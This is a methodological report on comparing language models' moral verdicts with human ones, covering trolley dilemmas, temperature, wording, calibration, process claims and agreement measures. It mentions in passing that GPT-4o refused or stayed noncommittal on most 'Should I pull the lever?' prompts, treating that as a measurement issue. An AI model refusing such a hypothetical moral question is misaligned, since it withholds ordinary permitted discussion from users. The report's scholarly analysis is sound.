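# Comparing AI and Human Moral Judgment: What a Match Shows When It Depends on the Settings

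## What is compared and what is claimed

Researchers compare AI and human moral judgment by asking a large language model and a group of people the same moral questions and measuring how similar the answers are. A large language model (from here on, a model) is a neural network trained to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant. Some researchers want to learn whether a model could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. Others want to know how far people can rely on assistants that already give moral advice.

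The best-known question in this literature is whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley heading for five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, put this question about a thousand times to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They compared the results with two human samples, one from a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues and the other from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, much the same question.

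| Respondents | Permissible to divert the trolley | Permissible to push a person off a footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, 2,646 people | 89% | 11% |
| Many Labs 2, 6,842 people | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5, about 1,030 runs | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs per question | 99% | 0% |

Both models reproduce the human ordering, in which diverting gets far more approval than pushing. On the trolley question, GPT-3.5's approval is well below the human figures and GPT-4o's is above them. GPT-3.5 is 35 percentage points below the figure from Many Labs 2 and 53 below the one from Hauser and colleagues, and other samples would give different gaps. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 64.61% of participants rated the sacrifice appropriate when the researchers grouped responses on a six-point scale into two categories. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) lists an online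 poll in which 77% of about 8.5 million votes favoured pulling the lever.

The model's figure also changes with the wording of the question. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" instead of "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", 14% of its answers were yes. The difference in meaning between the two questions explains little here, even though an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do, because only 17% of the answers were "no"; the other 69% were refusals or noncommittal. In this report, a *setting* is any choice by the researcher that can change the measured likeness, and *parameter dependence* is the dependence of the likeness on such choices.

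### The two dilemmas

In the footbridge dilemma, the trolley again threatens five people, but the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Most people judge the two cases differently, even though the choice in both is between one death and five. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it, and philosophers have looked ever since for a principle that would justify the difference.

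The story comes in several versions. In Himmelreich's, the speaker is beside a lever. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a work on psychological testing of models, uses Thomson's version, in which "you" are the driver, and keeps her joke that "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track. For a model trained on philosophy papers, the joke is a very clear hint about the question's source.

A *verdict* is the answer to a moral question, such as "permissible" or a rating, without the reasons. In utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its results for everyone affected, while in deontological theories it depends on whether the act keeps to moral rules or duties, such as a rule against killing. When a dilemma involves sacrificing some people to save more, researchers therefore call the verdict for saving the greater number the *utilitarian answer* and the verdict against the sacrifice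 the deontological one. A respondent who gives the utilitarian answer does not necessarily hold utilitarian views. Himmelreich cites research on people by Kahane and colleagues, which suggests that utilitarian-seeming answers may go together with egocentric or even antisocial attitudes, the opposite of utilitarianism's impartial concern for everyone.

Most respondents give a mixture of utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models endorsed pulling the lever in the trolley problem and one declined to choose. A consistent utilitarian would also push the person, but six models rejected pushing, one declined to choose, and only Google's Gemini endorsed it.

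### How a model produces an answer

Given a question, the network computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the first word of the answer, about 70 of 100 answers from separate sessions will begin with "Yes". The 36% for GPT-3.5 is a share of repeated draws from one network, whereas the 71% for Many Labs 2 is a share of thousands of different people. Himmelreich notes that repeated draws from one network violate the independence that standard tests of proportions assume.

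The temperature setting divides the scores before the formula converts them. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token. If a provider discloses the scores, researchers can compute the effect of temperature without querying the model again. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for several OpenAI models and finds that their moral answers quickly become less stable as the temperature rises. On a test of whether models engage in insider trading, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that changing only the temperature moved one model's result by up to 48 percentage points, while repeated runs at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 points.

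Many recent models can also write intermediate text before they answer, and researchers can often switch this *thinking mode* on or off. Turning it on sometimes restricts other settings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models with thinking on and off, but Anthropic's interface does not allow a temperature of zero during extended thinking. The Anthropic and OpenAI models therefore ran at their providers' default temperatures and the other three at zero.

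The scores come from the network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of text. They then adjust the weights, commonly by having people rank alternative answers, training a second network to predict the rankings, and using its predictions to favour the kind of answer people prefer. This training can also lead a model to refuse certain requests. Himmelreich attributes most of GPT-4o's missing answers to such refusals, because "Should I pull the lever?" looks like a request for advice about killing someone. He infers this from the model's behaviour, since the same model almost always answered once he described the scenario or asked about permissibility.

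Changing a setting does not change the model's weights. The same weights can therefore give 14% or 99%, so any comparison with people applies to a model under particular settings. The literature uses "parameter" both for the weights and for choices such as temperature, which blurs the distinction. The systems between the user and the network, such as OpenAI's safety filters, are neither weights nor settings. Himmelreich suspects that a change in these systems explains why the yes rate fell from 30% to 14% between 5 and 14 March 2026, with the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt.

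### One study from question to conclusion

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked whether details that shift human moral judgment also shift models' judgments, and in the same way. They started from an existing collection of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang holds a group of strangers hostage, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Altered versions of this dilemma spell out the good consequences of the killing, describe the hostages' screams, or replace the strangers with "your family". The final set had 302 basic scenarios, which the researchers gave to 22 models.

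Before they had a result they had to settle at least eight things. The table sets their choices beside choices that other researchers made.

| Setting | Choice by Sauter and Schirmer | A choice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Three forms of the question, averaged | Himmelreich: describing the trolley case instead of naming it took GPT-4o from 14% to 100% yes |
| Answer order | Both orders, averaged | Park and colleagues: reversing the options turned GPT-3.5 from 99.6% "strongly conservative" to 99.3% "strongly liberal" |
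| Temperature | 1 | *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*: 0.7 in the main experiments |
| Thinking mode | Off | *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*: both off and on |
| Number of samples | 60 per scenario | *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*: three per scenario |
| Coding of refusals | Text-matching rules, then a model as classifier | Himmelreich: two coding rules found 13.7% and 43.6% refusals in the same answers |
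| Human sample | 132 people, 20 of the scenarios | Many Labs 2: 6,842 people, two dilemmas |
| Measure of agreement | Matching classes, and correlation of shifts | Park and colleagues: whether the effect found in people recurs |

Sauter and Schirmer's results changed only marginally when they repeated the work with thinking mode on. They also averaged over wordings and orders, which makes their figures less sensitive to any particular phrasing.

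The conclusion depends on how agreement is measured. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the probability that a model would choose the rule-breaking action and pooled the human answers to find the share that chose it. They classed each number as rule-breaking if it was above 0.6, rule-keeping if it was below 0.4, and ambiguous otherwise. Agreement is the fraction of scenarios in which the model and people fall into the same class. A model at 0.05 therefore agrees with people at 0.39, while a model at 0.59 disagrees with people at 0.61. Different cut-offs could change the level of agreement even if the answers stayed the same.

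For the altered scenarios, they measured how much the model's probability changed from the basic version to the altered one, did the same for people, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of changes across scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, agreed with people on 65% of the basic scenarios, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed the human shifts more closely than GPT-4o-mini when the alteration stressed consequences (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.40) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50). With so few scenarios, these differences could be due to chance. The published conclusion is only that a model that matches people on the basic cases does not necessarily respond as they do when the case changes.

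### Three claims

Everything so far concerns what models answer. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, define *moral performance* as the ability to produce morally appropriate answers for whatever reason, and the more demanding *moral competence* as the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the right answer performs well but has shown no competence. The distinction matters in practice because a model that gets familiar cases right by imitation may fail on an unfamiliar one.

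Published comparisons tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The *output claim* is that a model's verdicts resemble people's under stated conditions. For example, on twenty dilemmas, at temperature 1 and with thinking mode off, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts fell into the same class as those of 132 people 65% of the time. Comparing answers can establish this claim directly, as long as the claim includes the conditions.

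The *process claim* is that a model reaches its verdicts in the way people do. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), whose experiment Himmelreich repeated, come close to making it. Some psychologists hold that people who deliberate give more utilitarian answers. Pfeffer and colleagues found that a model built to reason before answering gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and they asked whether "logically smarter" models are more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic. But different processes can produce the same verdict. GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" in all 100 runs, which agrees with the human majority. When Himmelreich reversed the question so that "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still answered "Yes" in 91 runs. Its agreement with people on the original question may therefore owe more to a tendency to answer "Yes" than to any weighing of lives.

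Mismatches can mislead in the same way. If the refusals went unreported, readers could mistake GPT-4o's 14% for a deontological conviction. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues more broadly that Delphi's success at predicting common ethical intuitions does not show moral reasoning. It cites experiments in which rewording a case, without changing its moral content, reversed models' verdicts. Matching verdicts are not enough to support a claim about process, which also needs evidence from controlled changes to the case, the reasons a model writes, or the inside of the network.

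The *theory claim* is that a model's verdicts support or undermine a moral theory or a theory of moral psychology. Someone might argue that since capable models agree on diverting the trolley, good reasoning favours utilitarianism. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory says that a fast emotional reaction competes with slower deliberation in moral judgment. A critic might argue that a text predictor also approves of diverting the trolley and rejects pushing someone in front of it, so emotion isn't needed to explain the human pattern.

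Each argument needs a premise that the survey cannot establish. The argument for utilitarianism assumes that models are reliable judges of what is right, and their agreement with people shows this only if people are reliable judges too. The argument against Greene assumes that models arrive at the pattern by a process humans could also use, which is a process claim. Training text is a problem for both arguments. Sauter and Schirmer avoided trolley problems partly because they are discussed so often online that models were probably trained on those discussions. If a model's verdict on the footbridge case repeats what people have written about it, that verdict adds little independent evidence to what people already think.

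## What a match can show when the settings were free to vary

Suppose 62% of people say it is permissible to divert the trolley, and a researcher tries several temperatures until a model gives that answer in 62% of its runs. Choosing settings to bring a model's answers closer to human data is called *calibration*. It is fine for some purposes, such as when a researcher only wants a cheap stand-in for survey participants. The output claim stays true as long as it includes the settings. The process claim is harder to support this way, because a researcher who was free to adjust the settings might have found a match whatever process the model used.

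### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists met this problem in their own theories long before language models. A quantitative theory of learning or memory usually contains a few free parameters, which are numbers the theory does not fix, such as a learning rate. The researcher adjusts these numbers until the theory's predictions come close to the data, then offers the close fit as support for the theory. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) call using the fit this way a mistake.

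A good fit alone does not show how flexible the theory is, or which results it could not have fitted. A theory of forgetting that could fit people who remember more every day equally well gains no support from fitting people who forget. The reader also needs to know how variable the data are. If a theory rules out every value below 50%, and the data are compatible with anything from 40% to 80%, the data have hardly tested it. Finally, if the theory rules out only results that nobody expected anyway, a good fit gives it little support. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what the theory predicts across all values of its free parameters, checking how firmly the results agree with those predictions, and asking whether other plausible results would have contradicted the theory.

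Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler found flaws in the three psychological examples. They accepted the other three as good practice, because it was easy to see how the data might have contradicted those theories. This makes the historical claim hard to refute, since any fit that could plausibly have failed no longer counts as a counterexample. But even if the historical claim is wrong, passing a test that a theory was bound to pass is no reason to believe the theory. Psychologists still disagree about how to measure how persuasive a fit is, and Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) reject one proposed method in *Model flexibility analysis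 does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*.

Noise in the data makes the problem worse. Pitt and Myung point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that researchers who pick the best-fitting theory assume it is the closest to the real cognitive process. That would be reasonable if measurements contained no error, but instruments are imprecise, participants differ from each other, and the same person performs differently at different times. A very flexible theory can fit this noise along with the underlying pattern, so it can fit the data better than a less flexible theory that is closer to the truth.

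Anyone who cites a language model's agreement with people as evidence of a shared process is using the model as if it were a theory of moral psychology, with its settings as free parameters. Pylyshyn (1980) described this "degrees of freedom" problem in *Computation and cognition*, arguing that computational theories of the mind are ad hoc unless something limits how far their builders can adjust them after seeing the observations. Some settings, such as the wording of the question, can vary almost without limit, but temperature is a single number with a known formula, so one can work out exactly which human results changing it can reproduce.

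### Matching people by temperature alone

Take a model that must answer "Yes" or "No" with a single token, and suppose the network's score for "Yes" is 1 point higher than its score for "No". (The scores in these examples are illustrative, not measurements.) The standard formula divides each score by the temperature T, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by the sum of the two. For "Yes" this simplifies to:

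P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T))

The share of "Yes" is 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. A researcher can therefore match a human figure of 62% by setting the temperature to 2, or one of 73% by setting it to 1. The same model can also match two human samples with different results. On the trolley question, a temperature of about 0.48 gives the 89% that Hauser and colleagues found, and about 1.12 gives the 71% from Many Labs 2.

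A match is also easier to get when the human sample is small. If the 62% comes from 50 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%, and every temperature above about 0.9 puts the model's percentage inside it. With 5,000 people, the interval is only about 61% to 63%, and the temperature has to be between about 1.8 and 2.3 to match.

Temperature cannot change which answer the model favours. Since 1/T is positive at every temperature above zero, exp(−1/T) is always below 1 and P(yes) is always above 50%. Raising the temperature brings the share of "Yes" answers down towards 50%, and lowering it brings the share up towards 100%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*), so even a tiny lead produces unanimous answers. If most people had said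 "No", this model would have disagreed with them at every temperature, so matching the human majority is a test it could have failed. Once the majorities agree, however, some temperature will always reproduce the exact percentage.

A second dilemma makes the test harder because the data can then contradict the model, which a single percentage above 50% could not do. Suppose the same model scores "Yes" 1 point *lower* than "No" on the footbridge question. The log odds of "Yes" equal the score difference divided by T, so one temperature has to fit both questions. At 0.48 the model gives 89% for the trolley and 11% for the footbridge, matching the figures from Hauser and colleagues. No temperature gives both figures from Many Labs 2. At 1.12 the model matches the 71% for the trolley but gives 29% for the footbridge, where the human figure was 17%. With other score differences the model could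 match Many Labs 2 and miss Hauser and colleagues.

The guarantee about the favoured answer also depends on each verdict being a single token. Suppose the model can begin a negative answer with any of three tokens, each scoring 1 point below "Yes", and the researcher counts all three as "No". The share of "Yes" is then 71% at T = 0.5 but only 35% at T = 2.

The guarantee fails for a deeper reason when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The temperature then affects which reasoning the model writes, and that reasoning affects the scores for "Yes" and "No". Suppose a model starts either by counting lives or by citing the rule against killing, and counting lives has a 1-point lead. After counting lives, "Yes" leads by half a point. After citing the rule, "No" leads by 3 points. To get the overall share of "Yes", one takes the share after each opening and weights it by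 how often the model chooses that opening:

| Temperature | Runs that start by counting lives | "Yes" after counting lives | "Yes" after citing the rule | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 0.2% | 64% |
| 2 | 62% | 56% | 18% | 42% |

The model's majority answer has changed although its weights are the same. For a model that reasons before answering, even agreement with the human majority may therefore depend on the temperature.

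### Same answers, different procedures

Even if nobody adjusted the settings, two systems can give the same answers by different procedures. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan in which a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this multiplies (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. For the inputs 1 to 5, the product is zero, so the output equals the input. For 6, the product is 120, so the output is 126. Another program calculates the same product and then adds 2n − n, which always equals n, so the two programs give the same output for every input.

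Programs are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output as each other for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if each intermediate state of one also corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the corresponding states occur in the same order. The two programs are only weakly equivalent, because one doubles n and then subtracts n, while the other does not. Flanagan was willing to accept both descriptions as explaining the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens inside the computer, and that we can't tell which is right from its inputs and outputs.

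Comparisons of moral judgment do not even establish weak equivalence, because they cover only a limited set of dilemmas. Similarly, someone who tried only the inputs 1 to 5 on Flanagan's computer would have concluded that it just repeats its input.

Strong equivalence is a demanding standard. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), Pylyshyn argues that a program cannot count as strongly equivalent to a mental process without independent evidence about the mind's basic operations. A step that the program treats as basic might involve further reasoning in a person, in which case the program leaves out part of what it should explain. Few would expect a language model and a brain to correspond at that level. A more realistic claim about process might be that both count the lives at stake and give extra weight to harm used as a means. Such a claim can be tested only if it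 specifies which steps are supposed to correspond.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, think that researchers often infer a shared process from matching behaviour too readily. They criticise a branch of neuroscience that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and they reconstruct its reasoning this way: if a network's results correlate with human data, the network does what humans do; its results correlate; so it does what humans do. The argument is logically valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the first premise. Researchers can reasonably believe the converse, that if a network does what humans do, its results will correlate with human data. But inferring the shared process from that premise and a correlation is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes a street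 wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a burst pipe would also explain the water.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same from outside, one run by clockwork and the other digital. Both show the time, but nobody can learn how the digital clock works by studying the clockwork. They also note that researchers apply the faulty premise in only one direction. When a network misclassifies an image that no person would get wrong, researchers usually say that the network needs modification and seldom conclude that its earlier correlation with people was meaningless.

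One objection is that scientists rarely prove hypotheses by deduction. A wet street makes it more likely that it rained, even though it doesn't prove it. Guest and Martin partly agree. They accept that correlations can support a proposed mechanism when the researcher starts from the proposal and tests what follows from it, and that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But they insist that probabilistic arguments also need true premises, and that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They use an example from the philosopher John Norton to show that two inferences can have the same form while only the facts about their subjects make one of them safe. If you measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you know the melting point of other samples of that element. You can't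 infer the same about wax from one piece, because different waxes contain different substances.

The significance of a match in moral judgment depends on how often a system that works differently from people would match them anyway. Buller likewise argues that data are evidence for a theory only if they help us choose between it and its rivals.

### How much a match raises the probability

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a match should count. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a match if the model and people share a process, divided by the probability of a match if they do not. Multiplying the odds of a shared process before the match by this ratio gives the odds after it. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

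Suppose a match has a probability of 0.9 if the process is the same and 0.1 if it is different, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Someone who started with a 20% probability of a shared process, or odds of 0.25, would have odds of 2.25 after the match, which is a probability of 69%. One match can therefore be substantial evidence if the researcher chose a single setting in advance.

Suppose the researcher tries twelve settings and reports the best one. Two wordings, three temperatures and two rules for coding refusals are enough to give twelve combinations. If the process is different and the settings are independent, the probability that all twelve fail to match is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%, so the probability of at least one match is 72%. If the process is the same, at least one match is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is now about 1.4, which raises the probability that the process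 is the same from 20% to only 26%.

| What the researcher did | Match if the process is shared | Match if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one setting beforehand | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Reported the best of 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 3.7 | 48% |
| Reported the best of 12 | almost 100% | 72% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Fixed one setting, but training makes a match likely anyway | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

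Real settings are not independent, since the same weights produce all the answers. If the twelve settings tended to succeed or fail together, the chance of a lucky match would be below 72%, and if they always gave the same result it would still be 10%. A hand-picked match is therefore weaker evidence the more the answers depend on the settings.

Reporting all the results would avoid most of this problem. Under the same assumptions, a shared process should produce a match at about eleven of the twelve settings, and a different process at about one. One match in twelve would therefore be strong evidence against a shared process, but readers who are told only about the match will take it as evidence for a shared process.

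The last row of the table describes a problem that theories of memory did not have. A model's training text includes people's opinions about moral dilemmas and may include the test questions themselves. Ye and colleagues call the presence of test questions in training *data contamination*, and note that the model may then simply reproduce memorised patterns. If training on human text makes a match 80% likely even without a shared process, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. A match then raises the probability of a shared process only from 20% to 22%, even though the researcher fixed the setting in advance and did everything else correctly.

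This does not show that the model's process differs from the human one. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's training on next-token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. Learning to predict what people write about morality might have led the network to weigh the same considerations as people do. Someone who finds this plausible can start with a probability higher than 20%, but the likelihood ratio is still about 1.1, so the match barely raises that probability.

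### When a mismatch misleads

Settings cause the same problem for claims that models and people *differ*. Firestone (2020) makes this argument about image recognition in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He uses "competence" for what a system knows and "performance" for what it does when tested. His use of "competence" is broader than the moral competence that Haas and colleagues define. He argues that a system can share a human competence and still behave differently because something about the test prevents it from showing what it knows.

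He takes his examples from research on infants and animals. Babies who drop their favourite toys may not know that unsupported objects fall, or may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists found that infants looked longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. This fairer test removed the apparent difference between infants and adults.

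In another case it did not. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks this experiment makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the human competence for language.

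For comparisons of moral judgment, Firestone's advice would mean giving models and people similar constraints. If a model may decline to answer, or must answer with one word, the same should apply to the human participants. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A model that changes its verdict when the researcher rewords the question differs from people in this respect only if people keep the same verdict under the same rewording.

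Selective reporting also weakens the evidence from a mismatch. With the probabilities used above, a mismatch at one setting chosen in advance lowers the probability of a shared process from 20% to about 3%. But if a researcher tries twelve independent settings and reports only the worst result, the probability of finding at least one mismatch is 72% even when the process is shared. A mismatch reported this way lowers the probability of a shared process only from 20% to 15%.

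Explaining mismatches this way is risky, because one can blame the test for any unwelcome result. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson and colleagues (2025) point out that linking a theory to a particular experiment adds new assumptions. Their example is a study in which people do worse at a game after drinking coffee. This need not refute the theory that coffee makes people alert, because coffee also makes some people jittery, so the game may be a poor measure of alertness. Someone who believes that a model shares a human moral process can use the same defence when its answers don't match people's. The defence is reasonable if they can say what is wrong with the test and then run a better one, as the researchers did with Nim. If they dismiss every mismatch without doing so, no result could count against their view, so by Roberts and Pashler's reasoning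 no match could support it.

### How to make a match informative

The simplest remedy is to choose the settings before seeing any results. In psychology, specifying data collection and analysis in advance is called preregistration, and clinical trials have long had a similar requirement. Lee and colleagues (2019) explain that its purpose is to limit undisclosed flexibility and "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). They report that more than 100 psychology journals have adopted a related publication format, the registered report. For a comparison of moral judgment, the plan would have to cover the model version and the eight choices, from wording to measure of agreement, that Sauter and Schirmer had to make. Where there is no good reason to prefer one option, the researcher can plan to use several and report the results for all of them.

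Pylyshyn suggests constraining a model on independent grounds as another way to reduce the freedom to adjust it. A researcher who uses the provider's default temperature because the public uses it has a reason unrelated to the human moral data. The default may be a poor choice for other purposes, but nobody selected it because it produced a match.

Researchers who want to calibrate can do so on one set of cases and test the result on another. In the temperature example, they could choose the temperature using the trolley question, then predict the footbridge answers without changing it. When calibrated to Hauser and colleagues' trolley figure, the invented model predicts 11%, which is exactly right. When calibrated to the Many Labs 2 figure, it predicts 29%, which is wrong by 12 percentage points. The same procedure deals with the selection problem. A researcher can try twelve settings on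 the first set of cases and test only the best one on the second. If that setting matched only by luck, it has a 10% chance of matching again, provided the new cases are independent of the old ones, so the likelihood ratio returns to 9.

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in the calibration, and those cases must be really new. Replacing the trolley in a trolley problem with a tram hardly makes a new case. A held-out test also doesn't solve the training problem, because the model's training text may contain people's opinions about both the calibration cases and the held-out ones. Success on held-out cases is therefore good evidence for an output claim about similar dilemmas. To support a process claim, the new cases must also be ones on which a different process would probably have given different results.

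Some psychology experiments can distinguish between processes that produce the same output. Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and then asked whether a given digit was on it. A person could search the remembered list and stop on finding the digit, or always search to the end. Either method gives the right answer, but if people stopped early, they should respond faster when the digit was near the start of the list. Sternberg found that reaction times increased with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position. This suggests that people search the whole list, even though this is less efficient.

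Mistakes can also help identify the procedure someone used. Pylyshyn's chapter describes research on children's subtraction in which a computer model called BUGGY accounted for seemingly random errors. The researchers had to assume many detailed rules and subprocesses to explain why children made those particular mistakes. Correct answers alone could not have distinguished between so many possible procedures.

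Reaction times are of little use with language models because a network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. But researchers can design dilemmas for which two explanations of a model's verdicts make different predictions. Suppose the model either weighs the lives at stake, as people do, or repeats the usual answer to trolley problems. Both explanations predict that it will approve of diverting the trolley in the standard case. If the story instead says that the five people on the main track are already dead, a model that weighs lives should object to killing the person on the side track, while a model that repeats the usual answer should still approve. If a match with people on this new case has a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. Someone who gave the first explanation a 20% chance, and took these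 to be the only two possibilities, should raise that to 53% after seeing a match.

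## Survey comparisons of verdicts

Few researchers build dilemmas to separate two explanations in this way. Most take questions that people have already answered, put them to a model and compare the verdicts. In an influential early example, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of short moral scenarios with the average ratings people had given. The two correlated almost perfectly, and the article's title asked the obvious next question: *Can AI language models replace human participants?*

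Three years later, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reused 72 of those scenarios. They asked 727 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate how moral the behaviour was from −4 to 4. They also collected ratings from three OpenAI models and Qwen-3-32B, an open model. All four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or 0.98, where 1 is the maximum.

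### Correlation and agreement

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It does not depend on where the line lies or how steep it is. Suppose people give four acts average ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model gives them −4, −2, 2 and 4. Each model rating is twice the human one, so the correlation is 1, yet the average gap is 1.5 points. Checking for bias by comparing the averages of the two sets would not reveal this gap either, because both averages are zero.

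A second model might rate the same acts −2, −1, 2 and 1, swapping the two good acts but getting the others exactly right. Its correlation with people would be only 0.9, but its average gap would be half a point. Which model is more like people depends on whether the researcher cares more about ranking acts, where the first is better, or estimating how strongly people feel about them, where the second is better.

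Grizzard, Frazer and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, whose subtitle calls for measures beyond correlation. They found that ChatGPT tended to give more extreme ratings than people did, the same kind of error as the first model's.

The newer data have the same problem. The mean squared error in the table is the average of the squared gaps between model and human ratings. Its square root is a typical gap in points on the scale.

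| Model, on the 72 original scenarios | Correlation | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen have the same correlation with human ratings, but GPT-3.5's squared error is about three times as large. GPT-5 has the highest correlation, but its ratings are further from people's than Qwen's are. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human sample in half, the two halves' mean ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. Even Qwen's errors are therefore too large for the choice of participants to explain.

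High correlations are also easy to get when the scenarios range from obviously bad to obviously good. Suppose the human averages are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and a crude model gives every bad act −3 and every good act 3. The model does not distinguish minor wrongs from serious ones, but its correlation with the human averages is 0.98. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, this is a weak test, since almost any system that separates good acts from bad ones would pass it.

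Correlations were much lower on questions without such an obvious division. Dillion and colleagues also used the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys representative samples of adults in many countries. They took 38 questions about moral values, answered in 32 countries, from its 2022 module on family and gender roles, and asked two models to predict each country's average answer. On the 36 questions with fixed answer options, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.60, and those of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, at 0.50. Here too, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders, since Llama had the smaller squared error (0.34 against 0.43).

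Accuracy also depended on which people the models had to match. GPT-4.1's squared error was 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. An output claim that mentions only "people" omits this difference between countries.

### Matching the spread of human answers

A model can match the average human rating and still misrepresent human opinion. The average rating of an act is 0 if everyone rates it 0, but also if half of people rate it −4 and the other half 4. A model that always answers 0 matches the average in both cases, but in the second it gives an answer that nobody gave. To test whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers, researchers need a distribution of answers from the model and a measure of its distance from the human distribution.

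Two common measures treat near misses differently, though a lower value means a closer match on both. *Total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to make the distributions identical. *Earth mover's distance* also counts how far they would have to move. If every person answers 2 and the model always answers 3, the total variation distance is 1, but the earth mover's distance is only 1 point. If the model always answers −4, the total variation distance is still 1, but the earth mover's distance rises to 6 points.

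The usual way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to ask it the same question many times and treat each answer as if it came from a different person. Several groups, including Almeida and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning*, found that answers collected this way vary much less than human answers. This matters for anyone who hopes to replace human participants with models, because psychologists often study disagreement.

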